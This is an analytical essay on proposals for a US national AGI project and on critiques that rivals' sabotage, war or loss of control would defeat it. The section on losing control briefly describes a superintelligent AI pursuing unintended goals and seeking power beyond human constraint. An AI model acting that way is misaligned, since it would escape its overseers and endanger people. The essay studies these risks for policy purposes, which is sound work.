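# The case that a national AGI Manhattan Project would defeat itself

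## The proposal for a government AGI project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended that the United States race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a government programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. AGI here means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued five months earlier that such a programme was both likely and necessary. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024) that such a programme would defeat itself, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made another version of that argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025).

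### What the commission asked for

Congress set up the USCC in October 2000 to monitor how economic ties with China affect US national security. The commission holds hearings and sends Congress an annual report. It has no power over agencies, so its recommendations take effect only if others act on them. It has a reputation for hawkish proposals, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint.

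The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability, and it names two measures for doing so. Of the report's 32 recommendations, this one is first on the list of ten that the commissioners considered especially significant. All twelve commissioners voted for the report.

One measure is broad authority and funding for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Federal agencies mostly rely on annual appropriations, but a company that has to build a data centre and find electricity for it wants a longer commitment. The other measure is a "DX" rating for items in the AI supply chain. Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, suppliers must fill rated government orders before ordinary commercial ones. DX is the higher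 of the two ratings, so a chipmaker would have to fill the project's orders before those of its other customers.

The recommendation is short and leaves most of the design open. It contains no budget, lead agency, timetable or safety conditions, and the commissioners did not say who would own the resulting system or decide how to use it. Both measures they named would channel money and materials to private companies, which suggests a programme more like a very large defence procurement than like Los Alamos.

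The wartime Manhattan Project was a different kind of organisation, run by the US Army from 1942. The government chose the goal, owned the plants and the product, hired universities and industrial firms to do much of the work, and kept it all secret, even from most of Congress. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put the project's cost at about 0.4% of US GDP. The same share of today's GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion, would be at least $120 billion. In 1942 the government also had no atomic-bomb industry to take over or bargain with, whereas private companies already hold most of the staff, chips and know-how that an AGI project would need.

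The commission's definition of AGI also conflates two levels of capability. The USCC first describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is a demanding version of the usual meaning. It then adds that such systems would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system on a par with a competent professional would be an enormous economic asset, but it would not obviously settle a contest between nuclear powers. The case for a crash programme relies on the stronger kind of system. The commission has kept the definition, and its staff repeated it in the glossary of *Two Loops* (2026), a USCC paper on China's open AI models.

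### Is China racing?

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners and at the time an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", as ThePrint reported. Helberg said energy supply was a bottleneck for training large models and suggested that a public-private partnership could, for example, speed up permits for data centres. Faster permits would help private companies with or without a national project, and would be a much smaller step than creating one.

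Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee nearly the opposite in April 2026. He said Chinese policymakers are pursuing AI at every level, from chips to applications, but their goal is to put AI to use rather than to reach AGI. The commission's own later research fits Chan's account better than Helberg's. *Two Loops*, by USCC staff, describes a China that spreads open models through its factories, gathers industrial data from their use, and so builds an advantage that depends less and less on the most advanced chips. It warns that even successful limits on computing power for training might not prevent this. A country following that strategy is a serious competitor, but not in the race to AGI that the commission proposed to win.

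The testimony undercuts the claim that an AGI race was already under way on both sides and that the United States had only to decide whether to join it. It does not show that China would stay out of such a race. Governments can change their aims quickly, and a large US programme would give Beijing a strong reason to do so.

### Whether the call was repeated

Three months after the 2024 report, Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, about the AGI recommendation. As context, the article described Washington as keen to outcompete China and reluctant to regulate AI companies. Schriver and Kuiken, who both backed the idea, have since become chair and vice chair of the commission.

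None of the ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) openly repeats the call for a government AGI project, which had previously topped the list. On AI, the commissioners turned to denying China hardware. They wanted tracking technology in export-controlled chips and a rule that would let Chinese customers rent the use of chips above a certain threshold through the cloud but not buy them. They now used the language of a race for quantum computing, proposing a "Quantum First" national goal for 2030. They presumed that China was racing to build code-breaking quantum computers and hiding its best work, and warned that the first mover could gain an irreversible advantage.

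The second of the USCC's ten key recommendations for 2025 concerns "advanced technology competition" with China, but the text is in a classified annex. The recommendation may or may not be about AGI.

The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, devotes a chapter to China's efforts to control every layer of AI technology, "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), describes proposals for independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) in sensitive US uses. It also describes a requirement that exporters of advanced AI chips certify that sales to China will not crowd out US supply. The summary does not mention an AGI project, but it covers a list of thirty recommendations in a few paragraphs, so the omission is only weak evidence that the report does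 not propose one.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

The commission gave Congress very little reasoning for its recommendation. Aschenbrenner had already made the case for such a project in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays published in June 2024.

Aschenbrenner starts by forecasting that AGI is plausible by 2027, based on extending recent trends. Between 2019 and 2023, OpenAI's models went from writing barely coherent text to performing at roughly the level of a good secondary-school pupil. He attributes the gain to more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and techniques that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. AGI systems could then do AI research themselves. Very large numbers of them, running at high speed, might make a decade of progress in a year or less, which would result in superintelligence.

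Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its holder a lead large enough to overcome any rival, including one with nuclear weapons. This is usually called a decisive military advantage. He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a lead of two or three decades in military technology destroyed one of the world's largest armies while suffering few losses. If superintelligent systems compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, a lead of a year or two in AI could produce a similar gap. He thinks nuclear weapons would not close it, because better sensors might find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might disable them, and missile defences might stop any remaining missiles. Almost everything later in his case depends on this claim, but it has the least direct evidence, since nobody has seen such a lead tested against a nuclear state.

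Aschenbrenner expects China to compete for AGI once its leaders understand the stakes. He thinks it will have the means because it builds power stations faster than the United States does, can make adequate chips, and can steal what it lacks. This argument is stronger than Helberg's because it does not depend on China already racing to build AGI.

Aschenbrenner argues that the leading AI companies could not stop a determined foreign intelligence service from stealing their work. A finished model is a file, and the key ideas behind it can be explained in a conversation. He says the companies protect both about as well as ordinary technology start-ups protect their secrets. Adequate protection would require data centres cut off from outside networks, research in secure facilities, and intensive vetting of staff. He doubts that companies could manage this without the state's expertise and legal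 powers. If they failed, the US would lose its lead as soon as someone copied the file.

He concludes that the government will step in, probably by 2027 or 2028, and that it should. He thinks officials won't leave superintelligence to a start-up, just as they wouldn't have left the atomic bomb to one. The companies might become something like defence contractors, or join the cloud providers and the government in a single venture, with the core researchers moving to a secure site. He does not expect the government to confiscate the companies outright.

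Aschenbrenner trusts the state with superintelligence mainly because of who would otherwise command it. Whoever controls superintelligence might be able to overpower everyone else, including the government of the country where it was built, and he does not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to have that power. A company's internal rules are recent and easy to change, and they would be hard to enforce against a leader who held such a weapon. The US government has a constitution, courts, elections and a legislature, and its armed forces have decades of practice in controlling nuclear weapons through a chain of command. He also argues that a government with a secure lead could spend some months of it making the systems safe, while companies or countries in a close race could not.

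These reasons do not all support the same policy. Poor security at the laboratories is an argument for better security, which Congress could require of several competing companies without merging them. Only the argument about command specifically supports a state project. It holds if the constitutional checks on the government would operate inside a secret emergency programme, and if no outside body could impose comparable checks on the companies.

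### What the government has done

As of December 2026, the United States has no publicly known centralised project to build AGI. Private companies still develop the most capable American models. Aschenbrenner's forecast is for 2027 to 2028, so it has not failed, but there is no public sign of preparation on the scale he described.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is the programme most often compared to the Manhattan Project. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its aim is to apply AI to science, not to build AGI. It directs the Department of Energy to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, and to use AI there to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. In July 2026 the mission's announced work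 came to 278 projects and more than $5 billion. A crash programme would concentrate its money on a single goal, and the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would now be $120 billion. Genesis could still matter to a later AGI project, because it is building computing infrastructure and working relationships with AI companies inside the department that inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories.

Elsewhere the government has dealt with the companies mostly by agreement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged that month to slow development, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month. Senate Republicans blocked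 attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. If the government were determined to race to AGI, it would almost certainly have objected when two of its strongest contenders slowed down. It would also have wanted more than voluntary commitments if it were determined to control them.

*Soft Nationalization*, an August 2024 paper from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, anticipated something like this muddle. It argued that a single consolidated project was legally, politically and practically unlikely. Unlike nuclear physics in 1942, frontier AI already involved vast private investment and tens of thousands of people, and it reached into much of the economy. Officials would instead have many separate policy levers over the companies and would use more of them as their national security worries grew. The line between regulating a company and nationalising it would blur, with full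 public ownership as a last resort.

The commission's two measures would also give the government influence over AI companies. A long federal contract gives a company a reason to satisfy the government, and a DX rating lets the government decide whose orders come first. Owning shares would give the government more influence. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (August 2026) gives legislators background on that option. There were also open calls that year to nationalise AI companies. The paper treats government stakes mainly as a way to share the wealth that AI may create. But a government that bought shares for that purpose would also gain some say over the companies, and it could do so without Congress voting on whether to have a national AGI project.

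## The Manhattan Trap: why the reasons for racing count against it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the premises of the case for racing, including Aschenbrenner's central claim about the military power of superintelligence. They argue that these premises make racing a mistake.

*The Manhattan Trap* grants two premises. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require its capabilities to advance too quickly for rivals to match or disrupt, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrents. The other is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care above all about their own survival.

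Katzke and Futerman do not defend either premise, and many experts would reject the military one. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even AGI could make it safe to launch a first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys and isolate its systems from networks, and the attacker could never test its plan. If Fearon is right, both the critique and the main reason to race lose their force.

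Katzke and Futerman use the two premises to derive three barriers to winning: war, loss of control, and a concentration of power that could end democracy in the winning country.

### Espionage or attack

If Chinese spies could copy the project's model or its key methods, China would keep pace at little expense, and the US would have funded the project without gaining a lead. Katzke and Futerman think perfect security is impossible. Soviet agents got key information from the original Manhattan Project, and spies can use bribery, extortion and ideological sympathy as well as hacking.

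If the US did keep the spies out, China would face permanent subordination and might try to stop the project by force. It could use means short of all-out nuclear war, such as cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip plants, or even small nuclear weapons, and gamble that the US would not escalate. Tighter security could make such an attack easier, because it would concentrate the work at a few guarded sites.

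Katzke and Futerman name three conditions under which the US could race without a serious risk of war, and they reject each one:

- **Rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do.** In that case they would not be racing, and the US would have no reason to race either.
- **The US hides how far it has got.** This is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres, power supplies and chip orders, and whose researchers foreign agencies would watch.
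- **China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning that it would rather compete than attack.** This requires a very close race, in which neither side could spare time for safety.

The last point is a direct reply to Aschenbrenner, who hoped that a secure lead would allow some months of careful work. A lead large enough to allow this is also the most likely to provoke an attack.

Katzke and Futerman dismiss the first condition too quickly by assuming that states are already well informed. If China's leaders have not yet made AGI their goal, as Chan's testimony suggests, a US government could hope to finish before they changed their minds. That hope is faint, because the programme itself would probably alert them.

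The choice between espionage and attack also leaves out some possibilities. Spies might steal enough to narrow the US lead without closing it. A Chinese government falling behind might bargain, speed up its own work, or bet that superintelligence would disappoint. Katzke and Futerman claim only that a secure project may provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take up the empirical question of how likely that is.

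### Losing control

Even if the US avoided a war, it would still have to control the AI system it had built. Loss of control means that people can no longer meaningfully constrain what an AI system does. It could happen if developers gave the system the wrong goals, or if the system learned goals other than the ones they intended. A very capable system might also seek power because power is useful for almost any goal.

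Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely developers are to lose control of superintelligence, but they argue that the risk is higher if it gives a decisive military advantage. Losing control of such a system would be severe almost by definition, because a system that could defeat the armed forces of great powers would also be an existential threat to its own developers.

Losing control of an AI system would also be more likely if the system were powerful enough to give a decisive advantage. It would have to beat every other advanced AI system of its day as well as existing armies. Slow progress would probably not produce such a large lead, because rivals could see it coming and interfere, and the know-how would spread across borders. So a lead that large implies very fast progress, perhaps from AI systems automating AI research. Methods that controlled one generation of systems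 might then fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to develop new ones. A race would make this worse by drawing people and computing power away from research on control.

The argument about severity is the stronger of the two. Fast progress leaves less time to solve the control problem, but we can't infer from it how hard the problem is. Someone who expects control to be easy can accept every step and still think the risk is small.

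### The trust dilemma

Many people who dislike the idea of a race think it is unavoidable because it is a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman argue that the dangers of superintelligence make it a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with the following payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

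| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

The paper's payoff table matches its text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. If the row player's payoff came first, as is usual, a state would get a payoff of 2 for holding back alone and 0 for racing alone. It would then do best to hold back whatever its rival did, and there would be no dilemma.

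Katzke and Futerman say that a state should hold back if it has a certain minimum confidence that its rival will too. They do not calculate that minimum, but it follows from their numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/9. A state that saw even a 12% chance of its rival keeping an agreement should keep it too.

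That low threshold depends on giving racing alone a value of 2. If it is worth *T* instead, the threshold becomes 1/(11 − *T*). At *T* = 9, holding back is the better choice only if a state thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. At *T* = 10, a state gains nothing by holding back even if it is certain its rival will too. Above 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice however much a state trusts its rival.

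Katzke and Futerman argue that states could tolerate imperfect verification because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. But in all these variations mutual restraint is worth 10 and a mutual race is worth 1, while the confidence required rises from 11% to certainty. That confidence depends on how highly a state values winning alone. Katzke and Futerman put that value low because they think the winner would probably face a war, an uncontrolled system or the collapse of its own democracy. Aschenbrenner would put it much higher because he thinks a lead would make the US safer.

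In their other numerical example, which implies a far stricter standard, the US is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. It considers Chinese dominance and loss of control equally disastrous, so a state that wants to survive will build, because building is the smaller risk.

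On these figures, the US should hold back only if it thinks the chance of a Chinese project is below 10%. It must therefore be more than 90% confident that China won't start one, compared with 11% in the payoff table, partly because the example leaves out war. If the US project also carried a 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk of building would be about 24%, and holding back would be safer even with a 20% chance of a Chinese project. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on whether rivals would attack.

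### Could each side check on the other?

Katzke and Futerman explain that states sign few arms control treaties because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets too. They borrow a theory from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about when inspections can work. Inspections are more likely to work if inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, because then they need to see less. They are also more likely to work if the technology is not integrated into the economy and the armed forces, because then inspectors learn less about everything else.

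AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy would yet depend on a system that had not been built. States could keep training sites separate from the computers that run their military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring features built into chips could provide further checks.

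"The Manhattan Trap" notes in a footnote that verification would be harder if developers learned to split a training run among many smaller sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed. Either change would remove the giant data centre that inspectors are supposed to look for. It would also weaken the argument about war, which assumes that China could see a US project coming, because a project that is easy to hide is less likely to provoke an attack.

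The most capable general-purpose models now come from private companies, which train them in very large data centres and sell them throughout the economy. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the next training run is for a better office assistant or for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the military and civilian uses of general-purpose systems are nearly impossible to tell apart, and they write that a treaty should target "frontier general purpose systems". A treaty could avoid this problem by capping the size of every training run, whatever its purpose. But it would restrict a large commercial industry, and it would work only as long as size remained a good guide to capability.

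Vaynman and Volpe have since reached a gloomier conclusion than Katzke and Futerman drew from Vaynman and Volpe's theory. In their chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI, including AGI, in a "dead zone" for arms control. They expect that inspecting the underlying models would require access to algorithms and training data, which neither government would allow. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones. That might make an arms race less dangerous, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

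Katzke and Futerman regard political will as a bigger obstacle than technology. Willison (2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing frontier AI. Their request suggests that many people who build these systems do not think the tools are ready.

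AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), an adaptation of the paper, recommended starting with talks between the US and China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, so the name does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in Katzke and Futerman's sense. Talks could help the two sides reach a common view of the danger, but they do not give either side a way to check the other's data centres.

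### Whose payoffs count?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives a condition for when the race is a trust dilemma. Suppose that winning is worth *W*, that a catastrophe does harm *D*, and that nothing is gained or lost if nobody builds AGI. If the other side is holding back, a state should also hold back when the chance of catastrophe is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad.

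This formula does not include the harm from losing the race, so fear of losing cannot by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Greater harm from losing does make misplaced trust more harmful. In Katzke and Futerman's table, if holding back alone were worth −10 instead of 0, a state would need 58% confidence that its rival would also hold back, instead of 11%.

Some LessWrong readers have objected that leaders and citizens may want different things. One commenter on the post wrote that, for an individual decision-maker, getting superintelligence soon could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author replied that this probably does not influence government officials much, though it might influence the heads of AI companies.

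The objection holds even if no one hopes for immortality. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power as a drawback of winning, which it is for most citizens, but it could benefit the few people who would control the system. Leaders might also care more about a success before the next election than about a risk that would fall on their successors. War and loss of control would still threaten them, so they would not necessarily prefer to race. But they would probably value winning alone more than their citizens do, and the more they value it, the more confidence they would need in a rival, with the requirement rising steeply.

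### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model of the choice between racing and pausing, which two states each make once. Racing improves a state's chance of coming first, but a win by a racing state carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both, while a win by a pausing state carries no such risk. The model also includes how far ahead one state is, how much of the prize goes to the winner, and how uncertain the technology is. It sets the value of a safe win at 1 and measures the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale.

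Depending on these quantities, the model predicts that both states pause, both race, the leader pauses while the laggard races, or the two face a trust dilemma. Its formulas allow a rough calculation for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty. Both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma, and above that, each pauses even if the other races. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is less sure racing will bring victory has less reason to accept the danger.

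Anyone who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction would probably put the catastrophe cost well above 1.6. But in Katzke and Futerman's example, the US regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as loss of control. In a winner-takes-all version of this model, that corresponds to a catastrophe cost of zero, and two evenly matched states would race. The danger of losing control is enough to restrain states only if they regard it as considerably worse than defeat. Otherwise the argument has to rely on the danger of war, which Roussel and colleagues leave out of their model.

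Several of their assumptions favour pausing. They assume that a pause removes all risk of catastrophe and that a state that pauses can still win, so "pausing" means developing superintelligence more slowly and safely, whereas Katzke and Futerman want an agreement not to develop it at all. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure in light of surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely. They concede that the prospects for a moratorium currently look limited, but argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. Most of their evidence comes from Western open letters, opinion polls and government initiatives, which are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders see the risk.

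### Once a race has begun

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals who are already racing and must decide when to deploy AGI. Each expects the other to deploy if it waits. A catastrophe would hit both of them whoever caused it, so waiting offers no protection, and the expected harm doesn't affect the decision about who moves first. In this model, a bigger potential catastrophe only widens the range of conditions in which both sides deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and does not slow the race.

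*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is low, the companies race. When it is intermediate, both racing and restraint can be stable. When it is high, racing by both is no longer stable but restraint still is. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the US and China.

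The main difference between the two models is that Tan's assumes the winner takes almost everything and deployment is irreversible, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's assumes profits grow gradually and each company can respond to what the other does. A decisive military advantage looks more like Tan's prize, so if the racers' premises are right, the two governments would need to reach an agreement before either became convinced that the other was committed to racing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal progress for a time, and a secret government project would create the same problem.

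### From superintelligence to AGI

The commission asked for a project to build AGI, but Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence because it is the clearest case of a decisive military advantage. They accept that AGI might be different. A country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, whether or not it built it first, and its rivals could keep up by doing the same. China would then have little reason to attack a US project, and the US would have little military reason for a crash programme. The US might still want one for economic reasons, which the critique does not rebut.

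Abraham, Kavner and Moon cover that middle ground in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They assume that one of two countries will develop AGI, and that each chooses between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. A country has reason to speed up if the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place, is greater than the shared expected loss from the added risk. For example, if speeding up raises its chance from 50% to 70%, speeding up is worthwhile unless that loss is more than a fifth of the difference. When the loss is larger, mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable.

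In a version of the model with repeated rounds, countries also earn returns before AGI arrives. If faster development increases those returns, cooperation is harder to sustain. This is a serious problem for cooperation on AGI, because companies can sell each improved AI system they develop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racers may overestimate the benefits of coming first, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Unlike the internal critique, which grants the racers' premise that AGI would be militarily decisive, their argument does not depend on it.

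The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters less if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, as Aschenbrenner expects. If China's leaders believed that, they would have to treat a US AGI project as a superintelligence project from the start. The commission's definition, which blurs the two, gave them another reason to do so. The critique would largely not apply to a project that aimed no higher than the level of a competent professional, but only if the US could convince China that it would stop there.

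## Superintelligence Strategy: why rivals would sabotage the project

Katzke and Futerman argue that a secure national project may provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang go further and predict that rivals will sabotage any such project. They want the US to base its policy on that prediction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

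### The desert compound

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call a national project the monopoly strategy, because it seeks one state's complete dominance over its rivals through AI. They imagine the US government using its emergency powers over industry to send AI chips to a compound in the desert, where top researchers would try to build superintelligence. Satellites could easily see the compound, and a rival could attack it. Many of the staff would have to be Chinese nationals, because so many of the best AI researchers are.

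China would have two reasons not to wait and see how the project turned out. If the US kept control of its superintelligence, it could dictate terms to everyone else. If it lost control, the system might kill people in China as readily as Americans. The second reason applies even to a government that trusts American intentions. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of *Superintelligence Strategy*, says that even US allies would be gravely concerned.

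The paper includes a diagram of where a US project could lead. The branches depend on whether China disables the project or keeps up with it, whether the US stays in control once AI systems take over AI research, and whether that research produces a superintelligence or a "superweapon". In the example that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang trace, the US stays ahead and in control and nobody disables the project, but it produces no superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. They call extreme escalation the typical outcome and human extinction the worst, but "typical" is their judgement, since they do not estimate how likely each branch is. The example usefully illustrates how a bid for dominance can do diplomatic damage even if it achieves nothing.

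*Superintelligence Strategy* imagines the project as a single compound. The commission's DX rating would also steer chips towards the programme, but its contracts would go to several companies. A programme spread across several companies' data centres would be harder to disable in a single attack. It would also look less like a bid for dominance, because the same companies sell ordinary products. But their data centres are just as visible from space, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax".

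The argument also applies to companies with no government project behind them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks and Khoja say most leading AI companies are planning for one. A Chinese official who feared the outcome would have little reason to care whether the US government or a private company owned the computers. A national project adds a declared intention to win, and perhaps a more concentrated target.

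### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a standoff that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Under MAIM, a state that bids for dominance through AI expects its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds, rather than retaliate afterwards as under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

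*Superintelligence Strategy* calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) the default on the grounds that states already have the motive and the means to sabotage rivals' AI projects. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it even when little is at stake, and the largest AI projects depend on huge, expensive data centres and fragile supply chains. Deterrence could therefore begin without a treaty, as soon as governments understood their position. Many do not yet, so calling MAIM the default is a forecast. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt expected it to become the default "as nations wake up to this possibility".

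The threatened responses form an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and ends with threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. The lower rungs are meant to give the other side a chance to back down.

A government might try to protect its data centres from sabotage by burying them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building above ground and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling the machines and replacing their chips would be difficult. Spies and hackers could still get in, and rivals would have years to interfere with construction or threaten other targets.

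To keep deterrence stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* says each side should understand the other's escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities, keeping advanced chips away from reckless governments and terrorists, and using inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. This advice is awkward for any government because it means leaving some of the country's most valuable infrastructure open to attack.

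Some RAND researchers prefer the opposite approach. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain from attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

### Threats or agreements

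In place of a monopoly, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states. For competitiveness, they want the US to make more of its own chips, so that it depends less on Taiwan, and to use AI widely in its economy and armed forces. They hope the stalemate will eventually allow several countries to supervise a slow intelligence recursion together, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on sharing the benefits.

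Katzke and Futerman expect the same hostile reaction but recommend verified restraint. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call a voluntary moratorium unworkable, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think treaties would collapse without the threat of force. But they also want inspections, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as scaffolding for agreements that states could enforce. The main disagreement is about what would get governments to accept inspectors. Katzke and Futerman rely on a shared fear of the outcome, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a threat is also needed.

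The two remedies could also reinforce each other. In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, a state that valued winning alone at 9 would need 50% confidence that its rival would hold back before it held back too. If the rival could disable the project half the time, leaving the racing state with nothing, the average value would drop to 4.5 and the required confidence to about 15%, provided the sabotage did not start a war.

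The two papers are not fully independent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thank Katzke for contributing to their draft, and Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published the short version of "The Manhattan Trap". The papers' agreement that rivals would react with hostility is therefore weaker evidence than if two unconnected groups had reached that view.

### Would a rival know when to act?

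Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI development has no event as easy to recognise as a nuclear attack, which governments can see coming. The US could move towards superintelligence in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. A rival might also fail to find a hidden data centre, or might find it and misjudge what its models could do.

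Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help would be a clear enough line. They say that in most projections this process would take months or years to reach superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

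Unlike a blackout, the automation of research happens gradually and out of public view. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that its early stages may already be visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI engineers. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says that waiting until AI systems can run the research themselves is about as late as anyone could react. He would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would mean giving up or delaying some of the benefits of advanced AI.

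Abecassis also finds a circularity in the proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it may need the inspections to detect them. Threatening other targets would avoid this problem but increase the risk of war.

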